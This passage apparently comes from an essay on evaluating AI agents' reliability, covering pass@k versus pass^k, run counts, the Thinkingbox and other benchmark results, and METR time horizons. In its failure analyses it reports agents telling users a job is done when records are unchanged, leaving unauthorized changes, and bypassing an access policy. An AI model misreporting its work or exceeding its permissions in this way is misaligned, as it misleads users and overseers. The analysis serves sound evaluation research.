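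We also can't infer much from a base model's pass@k about what further training could achieve. Milletarì and Kundu warn that it "neither predicts nor bounds" performance after training, because it measures the results of repeated sampling from the model as it is now. In their own example, training raised a model's average success rate and left pass@20 almost unchanged, but other training might not do the same. Yue and colleagues themselves found that a model could solve new problems after learning from a stronger model's answers. Similarly, Nowell-Smith's reader couldn't have read *Werther* last night however often he tried, because he knew no German, but he might be able to read it after a German course.

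### Choosing a measure and a number of attempts

When someone can check the results and keep the best one, pass@k is the natural measure, and k should be the number of attempts they can check. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score a model would get if an oracle picked a correct attempt whenever there was one. Without the oracle, most of the benefit may disappear. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7 percent of the problems in one attempt, and 77.5 percent when the researchers used the tests to pick from 100 attempts. When they instead picked the attempt with the highest average token probability, it solved 44.5 percent.

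Imperfect tests cause a similar loss. Suppose a model writes a correct repair 5 percent of the time, and the engineer's tests accept every correct repair and one wrong repair in ten. In 20 attempts she has a 96 percent chance of finding a repair that passes, but only a 64 percent chance that at least one is correct. If she stops at the first repair that passes, it will be wrong about two times in three, a rate that better tests would lower but more attempts would not.

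Pass^k is more suitable for work that nobody checks, with k set to the number of jobs between inspections. If the engineer's colleague wants a 95 percent chance that the model will complete 100 similar jobs without a failure, the model needs a success rate of 99.95 percent. To show that at 95 percent confidence, he would need to see about 5,800 successes in a row. If he inspects the work after every ten jobs, 99.5 percent is enough, and about 580 successes in a row would show it. If the jobs vary, he should use the average success rate over the jobs he expects, for the same reason as the shop with eight different customers. He should also look at each failure, because pass^k counts a misspelt comment and a deleted database equally.

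The number of test runs has to be larger than k, preferably several times larger. For a model with an 80 percent success rate, the unbiased estimate of success in all eight attempts has a standard deviation of 37 percentage points with eight runs, 30 with ten and 11 with 40. OpenAI made 200 runs per problem in 2021 to estimate pass@k for k up to 100. In November 2026, Milletarì and Kundu at Microsoft used up to 40 runs per task and reported both measures at k = 5 and k = 20. They also recalculated the average success rate from smaller random selections of those runs to see how much precision the additional runs had added.

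An average over many tasks usually doesn't need many runs per task. With 100 tasks whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard error of the average falls from 5.0 percentage points with one run per task to 3.4 with five and 3.0 with 40. So five runs may be plenty for the average, while 40 are barely enough to estimate pass^8 on a single task. Using the same k for every model can also be unfair when one costs ten times as much to run as another. The test on Erdős's problems avoided this by giving each model a budget of 300 dollars per problem.

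Tests for dangerous capabilities need a different approach because a rare success may be enough to do harm. Someone who wants a working cyberattack can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. The relevant measure is pass@k, where k is the number of attempts an attacker could make, which may be far more than the tester can run. A model with a 1 percent success rate has a 37 percent chance of failing all of 100 test runs, yet an attacker with 300 attempts would have a 95 percent chance of at least one success. After 100 failures, the unbiased estimate of pass@k is zero for every k up to 100 and undefined for larger k.

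The right k also depends on how slow and dangerous a failed attempt is for the attacker. Testing code may take seconds, but following a wrong recipe for a toxin could take weeks and might kill him, so he may have only a few attempts. A low pass^k shouldn't reassure anyone in either case. If a model succeeds 20 percent of the time, it has almost no chance of succeeding eight times in a row, but an attacker with ten attempts and a way to check them has an 89 percent chance of at least one success.

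## How far apart are occasional and dependable success in current AI agents?

A hotel guest asks an AI support agent for a quiet room. The agent finds the booking and replies that it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* uses this example to explain why a test should check the hotel's records and not just the agent's reply.

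*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) used Thinkingbox to test 18 models, with 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks. The tasks come from five imaginary organisations: a shop, a hotel group, a car insurer, and the staff help desks of a bank and a consulting firm. In each attempt, the agent talks to a simulated user, consults the organisation's policy and changes its records. Tasks take four to nine actions on average, depending on the organisation. A program restores the database to the same state before every attempt and afterwards compares the records with those a correct solution would leave. Any missing, wrong or extra change counts as a failure. In 30 tasks, a language model also checks the final reply, for example to see whether it includes something the agent had to tell the user.

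| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 | Tasks solved all 20 times | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 68 | 31 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.28% | 84.81% | 11.75% | 44 | 77 |

Claude Opus 5 has the highest average of the 18 models, but its score drops from 66.5 percent with one attempt to 47.5 percent when all 20 attempts must succeed (pass^20). Kimi-K3 solved more tasks at least once than any other model, yet its pass^20 is only 17.6 percent. GPT-5.2 always solved 44 tasks, never solved 77, and solved the remaining 386, about three-quarters of the tasks, only some of the time.

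Most figures in the pass^20 column are slightly higher than the share of tasks solved every time. Li and colleagues estimate pass^20 by raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task solved in 19 of 20 attempts still counts as 0.36 of a task (0.95^20). Claude Opus 5 seems to be an exception, because its 47.53 percent is exactly 241 out of 507. The same calculation would probably give it a slightly higher figure.

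### Two models with nearly the same average

GPT-6 Astra comes fifth on pass@1 but second on pass^20. Its average is only one point above Kimi-K3's, so an evaluator who ran each task once could easily have concluded that the two were equally good. Astra always solved 231 tasks, never solved 147, and had mixed results on 129. Kimi always solved 68, never solved 31, and had mixed results on 408. Each model succeeded about half the time on its mixed tasks. The two resemble our imaginary models that both averaged 70, though they are less extreme.

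Kimi's 93.9 percent would make it the better choice for someone who can check every attempt and try again. But a business often can't try again as easily as Li and colleagues could, because a failed attempt may leave errors in its records. Li and colleagues analysed 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 81 percent of them, the agent had used a tool that changes records and then ended the conversation normally, as if it had finished the job. In 43 percent, it left a change that shouldn't have been there. Thinkingbox removes such changes before the next attempt, whereas a hotel would have to notice and reverse them.

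Astra looks better than Kimi for work that nobody checks, but only if the business can tell which requests are like the 231 that Astra always handled correctly. If requests arrive at random from the whole list, Astra gets about 42 percent of them wrong, nearly as many as Kimi. Astra's failures are more predictable, but that helps only if the business has run the tests and can send the difficult requests elsewhere.

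A gap between occasional and dependable success can appear in as few as three attempts. In *DMAIC-Bench*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 97 tasks in analysing industrial data. The agent has to check, for example, that a measuring instrument is accurate enough before relying on its readings. Depending on the model, the agent solved between 23 and 37 percent of the tasks at least once in three attempts, and between 10 and 29 percent all three times.

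### Small improvements and lucky runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) write in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that most researchers still report agents' scores from one run per task. To measure how much such scores vary by chance, they used SWE-Bench-Verified, in which agents try to fix 500 problems reported in open-source software and automatic tests check each fix. They combined three models with two scaffolds (programs that give a model its tools and return the results) and two temperature settings, then ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every problem, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

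Although nothing changed between the ten runs of a combination, the best run scored between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points more than the worst. The standard deviation of a single run's score was typically about 1.5 points. Suppose a developer changes her agent, runs the old and new versions once each, and finds that the new one scores two points more. With that standard deviation, two runs of the same agent would differ by at least two points about a third of the time, so her result is very weak evidence of an improvement.

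More runs would help, but she may need many. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that about nine runs of each version give an 80 percent chance of detecting a true two-point improvement at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a one-point improvement takes 36 runs, while two are enough for a five-point improvement. With 20 runs per task, as in Thinkingbox, chance variation of this size would move a model's average by only about a third of a point.

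An agent's total score can stay fairly steady from run to run while its results on individual tasks vary a lot. If the tasks vary independently, a standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks implies that two runs give different results on roughly 110 of them, with most of the gains and losses canceling out in the total. DeepSWE-preview, one of the three models, solved 34.4 percent of the tasks on average with one of the scaffolds. It solved 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5 percent all five times.

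The scores varied about as much with the temperature set to zero, even though that setting should remove the random draws. That setting also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average with the other scaffold from 31.4 to 20.4 percent. The remaining variation comes from sources such as rounding differences on the machines that run the model, which can lead to much larger differences over a long task.

In one example, a model had to add a short piece of code to Django, a program for building websites. Two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens, then diverged when the model wrote "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and eventually put the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory, looked at the code more carefully and succeeded. Like the twitch we imagined in Austin's forearm, the different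 word helps explain the failure but doesn't show that the model couldn't do the task.

The three models in this study are weaker than today's best, so evaluators may now need a different number of runs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra succeeded on some runs and failed on others for only 32 and 25 percent of the Thinkingbox tasks.

### Has reliability improved as much as accuracy?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, the customer service test that introduced pass^k. Each model attempted every task five times. It also attempted them with reworded instructions, with deliberate tool faults, and with changes to the data format.

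The twelve reliability metrics fall into four groups. Consistency is whether a model behaves the same way when it repeats a task, and robustness is whether it copes with changed conditions. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. The safety metrics measure how often it breaks rules, such as a ban on unauthorised changes, and how much harm this does. The overall score averages the first three groups and leaves out safety, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

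Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy had risen much faster than reliability. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules and gave more accurate confidence estimates, but their consistency improved little. Most models handled tool faults well, yet many did worse when someone reworded the instructions.

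This is a useful warning against treating a higher average as proof of more dependable work. But "consistency" here doesn't mean dependable success. If p is a model's observed success rate on a task, its outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)².

This measure of consistency equals 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. MiniMax-M2.5 would therefore get an almost perfect score on the Thinkingbox tasks, because it failed all 20 attempts at 504 of the 507.

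A model's outcome consistency can therefore fall as the model improves. Suppose its success rate on a task rises from 10 to 60 percent. Its outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to 0.04, while its chance of succeeding five times in a row rises from almost nothing to about 8 percent. So consistency scores can stay flat over two years even if users can depend on models for much more. With only five runs, the measure also somewhat overstates the consistency of erratic models. A model that succeeds exactly half the time in the long run will average 0.2 instead of zero.

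The Thinkingbox results suggest that dependable success has increased, at least for the tasks in that test. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 70 tasks in all 20 attempts, and Claude Opus 5 solved 241. GPT-5.2 solved 44 and GPT-6 Astra 231. Progress wasn't smooth, since GPT-5.4 solved 128 but GPT-5.6-sol only 82. Rabanser and colleagues didn't test Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so their finding may already be out of date for the best models, though the Thinkingbox results don't show whether those models would do as well on GAIA.

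They separate consistency from success because accuracy already measures how often a model succeeds, and they want to know what else distinguishes two models with the same accuracy. They answer the objection that a sufficiently capable model would automatically be reliable by pointing out that this holds only near perfect accuracy, which current agents haven't reached. Astra and Kimi illustrate their point well. Still, anyone deciding whether to trust a model with a task should read its consistency score together with its success rate.

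Two of the other consistency measures that Rabanser and colleagues use have little to do with ability. A model loses points if its steps or costs vary between attempts, even when it succeeds every time. That variation may matter to an auditor or an accountant, but a golfer who holes every putt with a slightly different stroke can still hole putts. The researchers accept that users may leave out measures that don't suit their purpose. Their 2026 conference version corrects a mistake in an earlier preprint's calculation of outcome consistency.

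### Reliability on longer tasks

An agent has more chances to go wrong on a longer task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure of this, the 50 percent time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a paper for METR, which evaluates AI models. A model's horizon is how long people with the relevant skills typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. This human time indicates how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

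METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how time horizons are measured. Professionals attempt most of the tasks, which mainly involve software, machine learning and computer security, and METR uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from task length. The 50 and 80 percent horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those success rates.

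Horizons have grown so fast that METR has had trouble finding long enough tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent range from 5.3 to 66 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a newer and harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. It found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

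Few people would give an agent 27 hours' worth of work if it had an even chance of failing. For them the 80 percent horizon is more useful, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a simple model of how the two are related. In this model, every minute of a task, measured in human working time, carries the same risk of failure. If h is the 50 percent horizon, the success rate on a task of length t is

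p(t) = 2^(−t/h).

The success rate halves every time the task gets longer by h, much as a radioactive substance decays. To find the 80 percent horizon, we set p(t) to 0.8, which gives

t = h × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32h.

The predicted 80 percent horizon is about a third of the 50 percent horizon, and the predicted 99 percent horizon is about one sixty-ninth of it. A model with a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours would have an 80 percent horizon of nearly nine hours and a 99 percent horizon of about 23 minutes. METR doesn't report 99 percent horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

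Time horizons are growing so quickly that even large gaps between them could mean fairly short delays. METR finds that 50 and 80 percent horizons follow very similar trends, and expects the same at higher levels of reliability. If they all double every 3.6 months and Ord's ratios hold, models that succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of a given length will arrive about six months after models that succeed half the time, and models that succeed 99 percent of the time will arrive about 22 months after them. Either assumption could be wrong, especially for the 99 percent horizon, which nobody has measured.

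METR's results also partly test the constant-risk assumption behind Ord's formula. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If Ord's formula applied to each task separately, GPT-5's success rate on these tasks would range from 40 to 63 percent, and all six runs would agree on at most 7 percent of the tasks, but they agreed on about two-thirds. Two tasks that take a person the same time can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for a model.

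A defender could say that the risk per minute is constant within each task but varies between tasks. That fits the GPT-5 results better, but it changes the prediction. High-risk tasks then lower the average success rate even at short lengths, so the 80 percent horizon is at most 32 percent of the 50 percent horizon, and usually less. For example, if the risks follow an exponential distribution, in which low risks are more common than high ones, the average success rate is 1/(1 + t/h), where t is task length and h is the 50 percent horizon. The 80 percent horizon is then exactly a quarter of h.

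The risk may also vary within a task, because an agent that notices its mistakes can correct them, and one difficult step may matter more than hours of routine work. We can't test this from completion rates alone, since we would have to know when in each task the agent went wrong.

A horizon of 27 hours therefore doesn't mean that a second attempt at a failed 27-hour task has an even chance of success. If the model behaves like GPT-5, many of the tasks it fails are ones it would fail every time.

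### How much of the gap belongs to the model?

When a Thinkingbox agent succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next, the conversation has changed as well as the seed. GPT-5.4-mini, a small language model, plays the user, and it opens with the same message each time but words its later replies differently. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore measure how a model handles a range of conversations, not exact repetitions of one.

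The simulated user may also say something false. Li and colleagues had two other models check 19,390 of its replies for contradictions and for claims that could affect the task but had no basis in its instructions or the conversation. The checkers flagged 6.3 percent of the replies. People who reviewed 60 of the flagged replies agreed with only about half of the flags, so the true rate may be nearer 3 percent. The checkers flagged 24 percent of the replies to GPT-5.2 but less than 2 percent of those to Claude Opus 5, perhaps because GPT-5.2 asks for details that the user doesn't have. Some of GPT-5.2's inconsistency may come from such replies, though nobody has measured how many failures they caused.

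Technical errors count as failures too. In the same audit, 63 of the 9,157 conversations in which the simulated user wrote at least one reply ended in a technical error (about 0.7 percent). That hardly affects an average, but at this rate even an agent that never made a mistake would complete all 20 attempts at a task only 87 percent of the time. The more successes in a row a measure requires, the more technical errors outside the model lower its score.

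We can get some idea of how much these outside causes matter by comparing models. Claude Opus 5 always solved 241 tasks and Kimi-K3 always solved 68, so Opus always solved at least 173 tasks that Kimi didn't always solve. Kimi never solved 31 tasks, which leaves at least 142 that Opus solved every time and Kimi solved only sometimes. Both models had the same tools, grader and kind of simulated user. Since Opus solved those tasks 20 times in a row, most of Kimi's inconsistency on them probably comes from Kimi. We can't be certain, because the two models may have had different rates of technical errors, and the user's replies depend partly on what the agent asks.

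Even then, Li and colleagues found Kimi inconsistent under particular settings, with the temperature at 1 and a medium amount of reasoning. A different temperature or more reasoning might have given steadier results. Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under some background conditions. If they're right, 20 attempts under one set of conditions can't show that Kimi lacks the capability.

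Tool errors often result from the agent's own mistakes rather than an outside cause. Li and colleagues classed an average of 80 percent of each model's failures as "tool usage", which covers any attempt where a tool reported an error, a lookup failed or a required condition wasn't met, and the agent didn't recover. In one case, an employee who could read a company's admin panel asked for permission to make changes as well. Under the policy, the agent should have treated this as a new request for access, but it tried to grant the permission directly. The tool was working properly and rejected the attempt because the employee already had access to the panel.

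If a faulty grader rejects the right answer every time, the model fails every attempt, which lowers its average without making it look inconsistent. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Accuracy was much higher on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set, but consistency wasn't reliably better. In Thinkingbox, at most 31 tasks can be impossible to pass, because Kimi passed all the others at least once.

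Graders can also be too lenient or too strict. In 477 of the Thinkingbox tasks, the grader doesn't check what the agent tells the user, so an agent could cancel the right booking, say that it hadn't, and still pass. In Peng and colleagues' test, an attempt fails if the agent carries out an analysis that an earlier check has ruled out, even if its report never uses the result. Experts reviewed 32 such failures. In 17, the report drew a forbidden conclusion or recommended a forbidden action. In the other 15, the agent had left out the invalid result or used an alternative the experts accepted.

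An agent's success rate also depends on its instructions. Peng and colleagues tested models at points where the data could call for either continuing or stopping or changing course. The models chose correctly 92 percent of the time when they should have continued, but only 19 percent of the time when they should have stopped or changed course. Often they had already calculated and reported the figure that should have led them to do so. When the researchers added that stopping for a good reason would count as finishing the task, GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 23 to 79 percent in cases where it should have stopped or changed course, but fell from 82 to 67 percent in cases where it should have continued. DeepSeek-v4-pro's success rate in cases where it should have stopped or changed course stayed at 23 percent. Astra could therefore usually recognise when to stop but usually carried on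 under the original instructions, so most of its original failures to stop were not random slips that another seed might have avoided.
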